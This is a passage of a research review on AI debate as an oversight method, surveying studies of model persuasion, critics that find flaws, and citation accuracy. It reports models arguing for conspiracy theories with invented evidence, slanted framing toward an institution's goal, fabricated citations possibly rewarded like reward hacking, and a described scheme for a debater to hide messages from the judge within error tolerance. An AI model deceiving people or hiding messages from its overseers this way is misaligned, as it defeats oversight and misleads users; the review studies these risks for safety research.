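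Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how often models give up a position. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor who had been told which answer to defend and faced no opponent. The models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations where they defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. When the participant disagreed at the start, a model that did not concede persuaded the participant 71% of the time, compared with 8% for a model that did. Even a few concessions by models defending false answers therefore make the truth look more persuasive.

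Nearly half of these concessions came from one question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The models had to argue that it would reach half its tenth-day size on day five, which is harder to defend than most false answers because simple arithmetic gives day nine.

The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, and the fourth used GPT-5, which never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions that produced the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of false-side conversations on the questions they kept. GPT-5 may simply follow instructions better. If so, experiments with newer models may find a smaller advantage for the truth even if false arguments are as weak as before.

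Models differ in how often they comply when told to argue for a falsehood. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told four models to argue for conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro tried to in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21%, and usually argued against the theory instead. If a debate experiment assigned GPT-5.2 such a theory, the honest side would win easily and the result would reveal little about the arguments.

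The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues also used human advisors, who answered the questions themselves before learning which side to take. This let the researchers separate the effect of truth from the effect of belief. In the final conversation of each session, advisors defending their own answer persuaded the other person 56% of the time when it was true and 43% when it was false. Advisors defending the opposite of their own answer succeeded 74% of the time when the answer they defended was true and 26% when it was false. Overall, believing an answer did not make advisors more persuasive, though they were worst at defending falsehoods they did not believe. The researchers could not separate truth from belief for language models, because the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally.

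Elasky and colleagues prefer a baseline in which the consultant chooses its own answer, because assigning sides forces some models to argue for what they think is false.

### How the truth does without an opponent

If true answers are easier to argue for in general, they should persuade people more often than false ones, even when nobody contradicts the false ones. Jones and colleagues found a modest advantage for the truth. Across all four experiments, models arguing for the truth persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them, compared with 71% when arguing for a falsehood. For GPT-5 alone, the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Human advisors were less persuasive, but the gap was larger, with 65% for the truth and 33% for a falsehood.

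The advantage of arguing for the truth depended on how confident the listener was at the start. In the study's statistical model, it was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident in their own answer and about one point for people who were 50% confident. Confident people who were right resisted false arguments, while unsure people were about equally easy to persuade of the truth or a falsehood. This is discouraging for oversight, because a judge who needs a debate is usually unsure of the answer.

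In four experiments, Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and discuss it with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against, but the difference was not significant. Of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 moved belief by 23.2 points toward the theory and 17.1 away from it, Grok 4 by 20.9 and 18.5, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 and 25.3. These models were allowed to invent evidence.

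The researchers then told the participants whom a model had misled what it had done, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief to about six points below its starting level. An opponent in a debate would also rebut false claims, so the result gives some support to the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. But the rebuttal came with the researchers' disclosure that the first model had been misleading, and that model could not reply. A judge in a debate hears two debaters accuse each other and has no such disclosure to rely on.

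### Do models argue for what they believe?

Carro and colleagues tested models' beliefs directly on moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models for their views on 300 questions, then asked again in different words. They dropped 155 of the questions because at least one model answered inconsistently. Cross-examination needs consistent debaters, so this is a bad sign for it, though models may be more consistent on factual questions.

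For the remaining 145 questions, the researchers described a judge whose opinions conflicted with the model's own and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would favor, apparently because they expected that side to win. They rarely departed from their own view when no judge was described. Letting debaters choose their sides therefore does not guarantee that they will defend what they believe.

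All four models won more often when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's opinions could also explain the result. The judge, a smaller language model, picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. If its opinions resembled the debaters', a debater defending its own view would win more often without arguing any better. Consistent with this explanation, when another model compared arguments by the same debater without knowing the debater's views, it rated those *against* the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

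Debaters also need to notice when they are losing. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate policy motions in pairs and privately estimate their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Since one side must lose, the two estimates should add up to about 100%. The average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides finished with estimates of 75% or higher. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates started at 50% but still rose to 57.1%.

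These were estimates of the chance of winning a debate on an assigned side, not of the chance that an answer is true. Human college debaters are about as overconfident before a debate, putting their chance of winning at 65% on average. The increase in confidence matters more for honesty, because a debater that grows more confident as its opponent's objections accumulate has no reason to concede, even if it would be willing to.

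Models do change their answers in cooperative discussion. *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes pairs of models that discussed questions about cause and effect until they agreed. In 577 cases, the first model gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and the second persuaded it to abandon that answer. Confidence was still a poor guide, because models that kept their answers became no less confident, and models that switched often became more confident. Neither model was penalized for conceding, but a debater that concedes in a zero-sum debate loses. Training to win will therefore discourage honest concessions unless the rules reward them, for example by letting a critic agree with a correct answer.

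### Debating well and understanding the argument

Language models can already compete with experienced human debaters. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue over a motion. Its opponents were 20 experienced debaters, and five people rated each transcript without knowing who had written which side. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 on average score. It generally scored higher than the human debaters on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

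This shows that a model can debate competitively over six turns, but not that it argues better when it is right. Nobody checked the verdicts against a correct answer, and the model's advantage was in presentation, which helps a false case as well as a true one.

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, went further and argued that a model can debate persuasively without understanding the debate. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. Most of the models followed a set of formal rules about when to assert, question, challenge or withdraw a claim. Of the people who debated a model with these rules, 11% said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% of those who debated ordinary ChatGPT.

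The researchers then asked four other models and five professional annotators to mark whether each argument in the transcripts gave reasons, whether those reasons were relevant, and who had won the debate. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were also less consistent than the annotators. They chose the side whose arguments they had scored higher as the winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators.

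This evidence does not establish that models persuade without understanding. One set of models debated and another marked the transcripts, so the study did not find both skill and incomprehension in any single model. The annotators agreed closely about the parts of the arguments (0.86) but not about who had won (0.41), so a model that disagreed with them about the winner was not necessarily wrong. The debaters also date from the GPT-4 period. Still, the study gives a good reason to measure persuasion and understanding separately. A model could win often without seeing which reason supports which claim, and a debater that cannot see this will struggle to find the step where an opponent's argument fails.

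### Misleading with true statements

Fact-checking a debater's statements will not catch everything that misleads a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* recounts that when Michael and colleagues had human consultants argue before human judges, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests how a language model's summary of the same facts changes when it writes for an institution with a stake in the reader's decision. Each of its 160 scenarios supplies three favorable and three unfavorable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. The model summarizes them once neutrally and once for an institution that wants something, such as more customers. The researchers compared which facts appeared, how much space each received, their order, whether the numbers were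 kept, and how favorable the wording made the facts sound. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound small.

Having a goal rarely changed which facts the models included, but in all 12 model configurations it led them to put favorable facts earlier and use more favorable wording. The net share of facts worded to suit the goal rose by about 20 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and about 30 for DeepSeek v4 with extended reasoning. These scores measure the text rather than its effect on a reader.

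In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information when arguing for conspiracy theories. The share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average rise in belief in the theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Belief rose less partly because the model declined to argue for the theory in some conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief 64% as much as before, while saying mostly true things. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. The instruction to be accurate therefore favored the truth considerably, but did not stop the model from misleading people.

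A debate should do better, because the opponent can supply the missing context. Barnes and colleagues had already let debaters contest whether a set of true claims supported the answer. But *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that even a debate that ends in the correct verdict may not be safe. Many different arguments would usually win, so a debater can pursue some other aim, such as changing what the judge believes about a different matter, without lying or breaking a rule. It can choose whichever argument best serves that aim from among those that win often enough.

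They demonstrate this with the form of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice estimates a probability at each step and Bob may challenge her. The judge checks a challenged estimate by sampling, so it has to tolerate small errors, and Alice can use that tolerance to send a message. Suppose a computation has a million steps, each equally likely to produce a 0 or a 1, and its conclusion is not very sensitive to small errors. Alice can raise every estimate of the probability of a 1 by a tenth of a percentage point to send one message, or lower it by the same amount to send another. The protocol draws each result using her estimates, so the transcript will contain about 501,000 ones or about 499,000. Chance would typically move the count by only about 500, so anyone who counts the ones can read the message. Yet no single estimate is far enough off for Bob to win a challenge.

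Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which the opponent also looks for small errors that persist over many rounds. This leaves less room for hidden messages but does not rule them out, and it gives the judge more work.

A defender of debate could reply that this example is about leaking information, not misleading a person, since Holland and colleagues count information as disclosed whether or not the judge notices it. A defender could also say that the opponent's job is to expose slanted evidence. The opponent has a reason to do this when the slant affects the verdict, because it wins by correcting it. But it gains nothing by correcting a false impression about something else, and in self-play it is a copy of the debater and may have the same hidden aim. To detect this kind of influence, experimenters would have to ask judges what they came to believe about matters outside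 the question, as well as check whether they picked the right answer.

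## Can language models find the flaws in an argument?

An opponent in a debate can correct a false or slanted argument only if it finds the flaw. It has to notice that the argument contains an error, locate the error, and explain it so that a weaker judge can check it. It also has to leave sound arguments alone, because an invented flaw can make an honest proposer lose the debate.

Suppose a car drives 60 kilometers at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 30 km/h, and a proposer must work out how long the round trip takes. The proposer argues that the trip is 120 kilometers long and the average speed is 45 km/h, halfway between 60 and 30, so the trip takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. The right answer is 3 hours, because the drive out takes one hour and the drive back takes two.

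Suppose a proposer calculates the time for a round trip by dividing the total distance, 120, by 45, the simple average of the two speeds. A critic that solves the problem for itself can tell that the answer is wrong without reading any of the steps. If it then says the division is wrong, the judge will divide 120 by 45, find no mistake and side with the proposer. A better critic would identify the average speed as the mistake. But if it only says that the proposer should have used the harmonic mean, a judge who doesn't know what that is can't check the objection. The judge could check it if the critic gave the time for each leg of the trip. The same critic might also raise a trivial objection to a correct solution, such as that no car can turn around instantly.

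If a test scores critics only on whether they can tell that a solution is flawed, a critic can get full marks while blaming the wrong step. If every solution in the test is flawed, a critic can also get full marks by objecting to everything. A useful test therefore also measures how often a critic locates the flaw and how often it objects to correct solutions.

### From red teaming to trained critics

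*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a DeepMind model to write questions that would draw offensive answers from a chatbot, and a classifier to detect those answers. This is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures before they do harm. Half a million questions generated from a simple prompt produced 18,444 offensive answers, a rate of 3.7%. After reinforcement learning, the attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, so it was mostly exploiting one weakness. A critic in a debate has to convince the judge that an argument is flawed, but this attacker never had to explain what was wrong with an answer because the classifier recognized the failures.

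In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of short summaries. In one experiment, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had planted in each. Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers working alone. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques valid and 73% of the unassisted reviewers', so the assisted reviewers did not find more flaws by accepting bad criticism.

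The same researchers asked whether a model can explain the flaws it notices. They compared three abilities on one scale by having a model write two answers to the same question:

- Generation is the average quality of the model's answers.
- Discrimination is the quality of the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- Critique is the quality of the answer that comes off better after the model has criticized both and people have judged how valid and severe the criticisms are.

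Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and we sample two of them independently. Picking one at random yields a good answer 50% of the time, and picking perfectly yields one 75% of the time. If picking by the model's own ratings yields a good answer 70% of the time, but people who pick using its critiques get one only 60% of the time, the model can detect some bad answers without being able to show people what is wrong with them.

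Saunders and colleagues found that models' ratings did better than their critiques for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse for addition and reading comprehension. The gap for summaries was about the same in small and large models. The researchers suggested that part of it may arise because a model could recognize a careless writer by style and mark the answer down without having found a flaw.

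*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the people rating the critiques had a known error to look for. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

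CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Among the models tested, those that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, partly because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims. But this requires a person who can tell real bugs from invented ones, and debate is supposed to make that judgment easier.

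The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated flawless, most of it not code. In 24% of the cases where it objected to an answer, a reviewer who read the objection found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. A second reviewer without critiques rated answers previously rated flawless that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT had found real errors that people missed, but most of its objections did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

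### Locating the wrong step in a proof

Mathematical proofs provide some of the clearest evidence about current models, because experts can mark the step that fails. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones, and asked them to call each proof correct or give the number of its first wrong step. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a proof was valid, and how often its full answer was right, including the step number for flawed proofs.

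| Model | Olympiad: validity | Olympiad: full answer | University: validity | University: full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 72% | 87% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 72% | 77% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 71% | 78% | 70% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 71% | 48% | 82% | 72% |
| GLM-5.1 | 79% | 58% | 76% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76% | 54% | 77% | 61% |

For 16% of the olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 correctly judged that the proof contained an error but named the wrong step. In a debate, many of those objections would lead the judge to check a sound step. Some may have identified a later error, since only the first error in each proof counted as the right answer. But GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote the proofs, and a current proposer's mistakes may be harder to find.

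False alarms depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that people had graded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 77% for a small open model to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27%. Across the models, this prompt mainly caused rejections of correct proofs.

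Naik and colleagues read the verdicts on flawed proofs that models had accepted and found two common failures. The model sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes supplied a missing argument itself and then approved the repaired proof. A critic that repairs a proof this way may understand the mathematics well and still fail to report the gap the proposer left. One of the researchers' remedies was to tell the model to repair the proof and then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

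They also used an automated search to find 12 prompts that made a model check proofs in different ways. Using all 12, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, identified nearly all of 140 known errors, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. But with individual prompts, the model rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. To get a usable verifier, the researchers had to search again for a set of prompts that worked well when a proof was accepted if it passed at least 8 of 12 checks.

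Models also differ in whether they tend to reject correct proofs or accept flawed ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports a 2026 proof-checking test in which DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs and GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of them. DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28 of the 53 flawed proofs.

Even objecting to 12% of sound arguments would be a high error rate for a critic in a debate. Suppose the critic also objects to 90% of flawed arguments, and the proposer is wrong one time in ten. In 1,000 debates, the critic would object to 90 flawed arguments and 108 sound ones, so more than half of its objections would be false. That share would rise as the proposer improved.

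Errors in research mathematics are harder still to find. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested GPT-5.5 as a critic on 16 AI-written proofs of problems that mathematicians had met in their own work. Expert referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. GPT-5.5 had to quote each faulty passage and say what was wrong with it, and another model compared its objections with the referees'. It found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections were correct. When it first rewrote each proof as short blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checked the blocks separately, it found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were correct. With only 24 errors, these percentages are rough.

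An olympiad solution in the same study shows why the rewriting helps. The solution first proves that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. Much later, it treats this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. With the two statements side by side, a judge could see the mistake from one example, since the set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first statement but not the second.

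The smaller GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the errors in competition proofs when Barkallah and colleagues combined eight attempts. In 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected them, it still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight attempts.

### Explaining the flaw

Outside mathematics, researchers need experts to identify flaws in a piece of reasoning. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides expert annotations of flaws for research on methods like debate. Its datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. The model being tested judges whether a solution is correct and describes any error, and a second model compares that description with the expert's. The strongest models tested, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, date from 2025.

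On difficult medical questions, the best model identified the expert's error in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. On graduate-level science questions, the best result was 69%. When o3 could see a correct solution beside the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the expert's in 79% of cases. Some of the misses therefore seem to come from not knowing the right answer, and a critic in a debate on a hard question would have the same problem.

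The gap between noticing a problem and explaining it was largest for software. The best model distinguished correct short programs from buggy ones almost perfectly, about as well as the human experts. Recchia and colleagues then gave models an argument about whether a program was correct, which is closer to what a critic faces in a debate. The best model correctly explained the argument's mistake 77% of the time when the verdict was wrong, but 40% of the time when the verdict was right and the reasons were bad.

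That last result partly reflects disagreement about what counts as the flaw, since the human baseline was only 26%. But the researchers noticed that both models and people often missed errors in arguments with correct conclusions. A critic that starts by checking the conclusion would see no sign of a problem in these cases. Debate can tolerate some bad arguments for true answers, but if judges reward them, training will produce more of them.

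### Errors in scientific papers

A scientific paper is a more realistic test because the critic has to search a long document for the error. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used models to insert 713 errors into machine learning papers, each error invalidating a central claim. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, included the faulty passage among its top ten guesses 39% of the time and among its top three 19% of the time. A critic allowed only one objection would have to be much more accurate.

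Later models and more elaborate systems have scored higher, though on different tests. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 errors from 26 mathematics and computer science papers, each of which had led to a correction or retraction. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool, which splits a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 90% with the same model. In its single reading of one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim about abstract spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

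The researchers did not report how many false objections came with those finds, but they surveyed authors who had used an earlier version of the tool before submitting papers to two conferences. Over 90% called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said it was mostly or entirely factual. Feedback with errors can still help authors because they know their own work and can quickly discard a mistaken objection, which a judge who knows less than the debaters cannot do.

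Some language models report errors in almost every article they are asked to check. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether published articles contained "clear errors". GPT-OSS-120B answered yes for more than 90% of the articles in six of eight journals, and Gemma 3 27B did so for nearly all articles. Published work does contain errors, but the answers varied much more by model than by journal, so they probably reflect the models' own tendencies more than the quality of the articles.

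The choice of model also strongly affects how many errors a critic finds. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. With the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share they found. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Litvak did not count false alarms.

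Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 errors and missed seven. In all seven, he had deleted information from the paper instead of adding a mistake. This is a concern for debate because a proposer can mislead a judge by leaving something out, and the critic then has no false sentence to quote.

### Flaws that a machine can confirm

Some objections can be tested directly. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, anyone can run the program on that input. A computer can also recalculate a number or check a counterexample. Such tests make it harder for a critic to win with an invented flaw, and they give the judge a leaf claim that takes little expertise to evaluate.

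Wang and colleagues added this kind of checking to their proof critic. Their system breaks each step into smaller inferences, translates the suspicious ones into Lean, and tries to prove or refute them. This raised GPT-5.4's rate of fully correct answers from 72% to 81% on olympiad proofs and from 75% to 85% on university proofs. A translation may differ slightly from the statement in dispute, so the system filters out unfaithful ones. When the researchers relaxed this filter, the olympiad figure fell to 71%, slightly worse than GPT-5.4 without Lean. A judge who relies on a formal check therefore still has to know whether the formal statement means what the proposer said.

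*Auditing AI peer reviewers* describes a reviewer that looks up cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and runs code to test numbers. Its advantage in catching citation errors disappeared for machine learning papers, apparently because the language models already knew that literature well and so gained less from the tools.

Many important flaws in an argument have no mechanical test. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that examined 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. In another study the review covers, an AI audit and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found mistakes in both audits.

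*ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a similar pattern in five AI-written papers that people checked by hand. The numbers were almost always right. The remaining errors were claims that went beyond the methods or settings studied, and the system's own AI auditor had passed them. An automated test can't settle whether a claim is too broad, because that requires weighing what the evidence covers against what a reader will take the claim to mean.

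Debate could still be useful where mechanical tests exist, because someone has to find the failing input or counterexample before a machine can check it. But overseers have more alternatives to debate for those problems than for questions of interpretation, where the evidence that models can find flaws is weaker.

### When the critic is a copy of the proposer

In self-play, a network that does not detect that a claim is false may assert it as the proposer and fail to challenge it as the critic. The judge then does not see the decisive objection. In an obfuscated argument, by contrast, both debaters may detect that the conclusion is wrong.

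A model can sometimes catch its own mistakes, because recognizing an error is often easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. They did not know whether this would continue if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues warned that biases learned from training data limit both the attacking model and the classifier, so failures on a topic that both neglect will go unnoticed.

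Running a model repeatedly can help reveal its blind spots, because another reading should sometimes catch an error it missed by chance. On the research proofs in Barkallah and colleagues' test, further readings by GPT-5.5 found almost no errors beyond the original 54%, unless it first rewrote the proofs as blocks. Its misses were therefore mostly systematic. In Litvak's test, different systems missed partly different errors, so combining them raised the total caught from 71 to 93. But combining critics also combines their false alarms, which a judge has to sort through. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per reading and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. After ten readings, a person would have about 100 objections to check for one critical error.

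These experiments do not isolate the effect of using a copy of a model as its critic. The research proofs came from several AI systems, and Litvak planted the errors in his test. A direct experiment would compare how well a copy of a model finds that model's natural mistakes with how well a different critic does, where both critics are equally good at finding flaws in other work.

A model's blind spots may also come from how it reads an argument rather than from what it knows. Barkallah and colleagues describe earlier work in which one model proposed proofs and another graded them, and the grader could miss a basic mistake shared by a whole family of proofs. The researchers addressed this by extracting the doubtful claims and having a model check them without the surrounding proof. The improvement from rewriting proofs as blocks also suggests that seeing the relevant claims in isolation can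 help a model find some errors it would otherwise miss. A critic in self-play could check claims this way before making its objection.

In his 2022 interview with AXRP, Irving favored having a model attack a copy of itself because a good attacker has to know its target, and a model automatically knows itself if it has some grasp of its own characteristics. His team had used the same language model as attacker and target partly for this reason, but had not tested whether a different attacker would do worse. The attacker's later success doesn't show self-knowledge either, since it learned to ask about invisibility from thousands of rewards, and another model might have learned to do the same.

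Irving expected to need a variety of models attacking one another, as well as each model attacking copies of itself. A different model lacks some of the shared knowledge that cross-examination assumes, but it may catch errors that the proposer cannot detect. How much it helps depends on how much the models' blind spots differ, and all the systems in Litvak's test missed the same seven omissions.

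## Can language models support their claims with evidence a judge can check?

A critic who says that a proposer left something out has to show the judge what is missing. Argument alone won't do that if the judge doesn't already know the missing fact. Evidence lets a debate end in leaf claims that go beyond what the judge already knows. For example, a judge who doesn't know how long a passport application takes can check a claim about it by reading a sentence from the passport office's website.

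A quotation helps a judge only if it appears on a real page and supports the debater's claim. Even then, evidence on another page could change the judge's conclusion. Language models with access to sources now mostly quote real pages accurately, but they often claim more than their quotations support.

### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that supports its answers with quotations. Irving presented it in 2022 as one part of debate. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search and passes the top results to a language model, which writes a short answer followed by a quotation. While the model is quoting, the software lets it produce only text that appears word for word in the retrieved page, so it cannot invent a quotation. The system generates up to 64 answers this way,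 using different pages, and a second model scores each answer together with its quotation. The user sees the highest-scoring answer, or "I don't know" if its score falls below a threshold.

The researchers trained the scoring model, called a reward model, on about 33,000 pairs of answers rated by people. Raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation. They recorded whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, then said which answer they preferred. The researchers also used the reward model's scores to train the answering model by reinforcement learning.

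In 2022, raters judged the best version's answers both plausible and supported on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, these figures rose above 90% and 80%.

The ratings do not measure truth, because raters compared each answer with its quotation and did not research the question. On a test designed to draw out false answers, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible, but only 22% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Requiring a quotation encouraged such answers, because few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a true answer was hard to support. Irving told AXRP that he thought supported but false answers were infrequent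 on the two main sets of questions, though the team had no good estimate.

### Sources that do not exist

In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two attorneys in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented (Verma, 2026, *Is this Citation on Point?*). Software can catch most invented citations by looking them up.

Models still invent many sources when they cite from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that between 10% and 98% of responses contained a fabricated reference, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%.

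Searching the web helps a great deal. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited in answers to 100 research questions. They counted an address as invented if it was dead and the Internet Archive had no copy, and by that measure 3% to 13% were invented. When they gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1%. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined real and replayed conversations with four newer chatbots and found that only 1% to 2% of cited addresses were invented.

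A judge who rewards citations without checking them could reverse this progress. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open models that had no search tool. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in models trained to follow instructions but lowered it in most of their base models. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Naboulsi did not show that rewards caused the fabrication, since a model merely obeying the request might do the same. But debate rewards whatever persuades the judge, and a later section describes debaters that fabricated quotations under training.

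### Quotations that are not in the source

Verma also describes a court filing that attributed the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable" to a real opinion, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. A text search of the opinion quickly shows that the sentence is not in it.

In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text test, software marked matching quotations in this way for the judge. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a newer system in which two models debate whether a video is a scam, and software marks each quotation as verified or unverified before the judge decides. The judge can see from the mark where the words came from but still has to decide what they mean.

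Exact matching rejects some honest quotations. *GRACE* (2026), which covers questions about Canadian law, describes a model that often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. An exact text search would have classified these quotations as fabricated, so the researchers also accepted quotations made of fragments that each appeared word for word in the law. Under this looser rule, a dishonest debater could cut an exception out of the middle of a legal rule and still pass the check.

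Most current models can quote a source accurately when they are given its text. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models sections of four medical guidelines and 222 clinical questions, and told them to follow every claim with an exact quotation. Eleven models attached an accurate quotation to at least 90% of their claims, and the other three were small models.

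### Quotations that do not support the claim

One answer in that study, from Claude Opus 5, recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation, taken from the guideline, supported the dose and its purpose but didn't include when to start. A reader who saw that the quotation was accurate and relevant might not notice that the starting week was unsupported.

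The table shows how common this was for six of the models. The last column also counts claims whose missing evidence was somewhere in the guideline sections the model had read.

| Model | Claims with an accurate quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Support found in anything the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 98% | 72% | 92% |
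| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

The stronger models had usually read enough to support their claims but quoted too little of it. Debate could fix much of this, because an opponent can challenge an unsupported detail and the debater can then quote the passage that contains it. A language model judged whether the claims were supported, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

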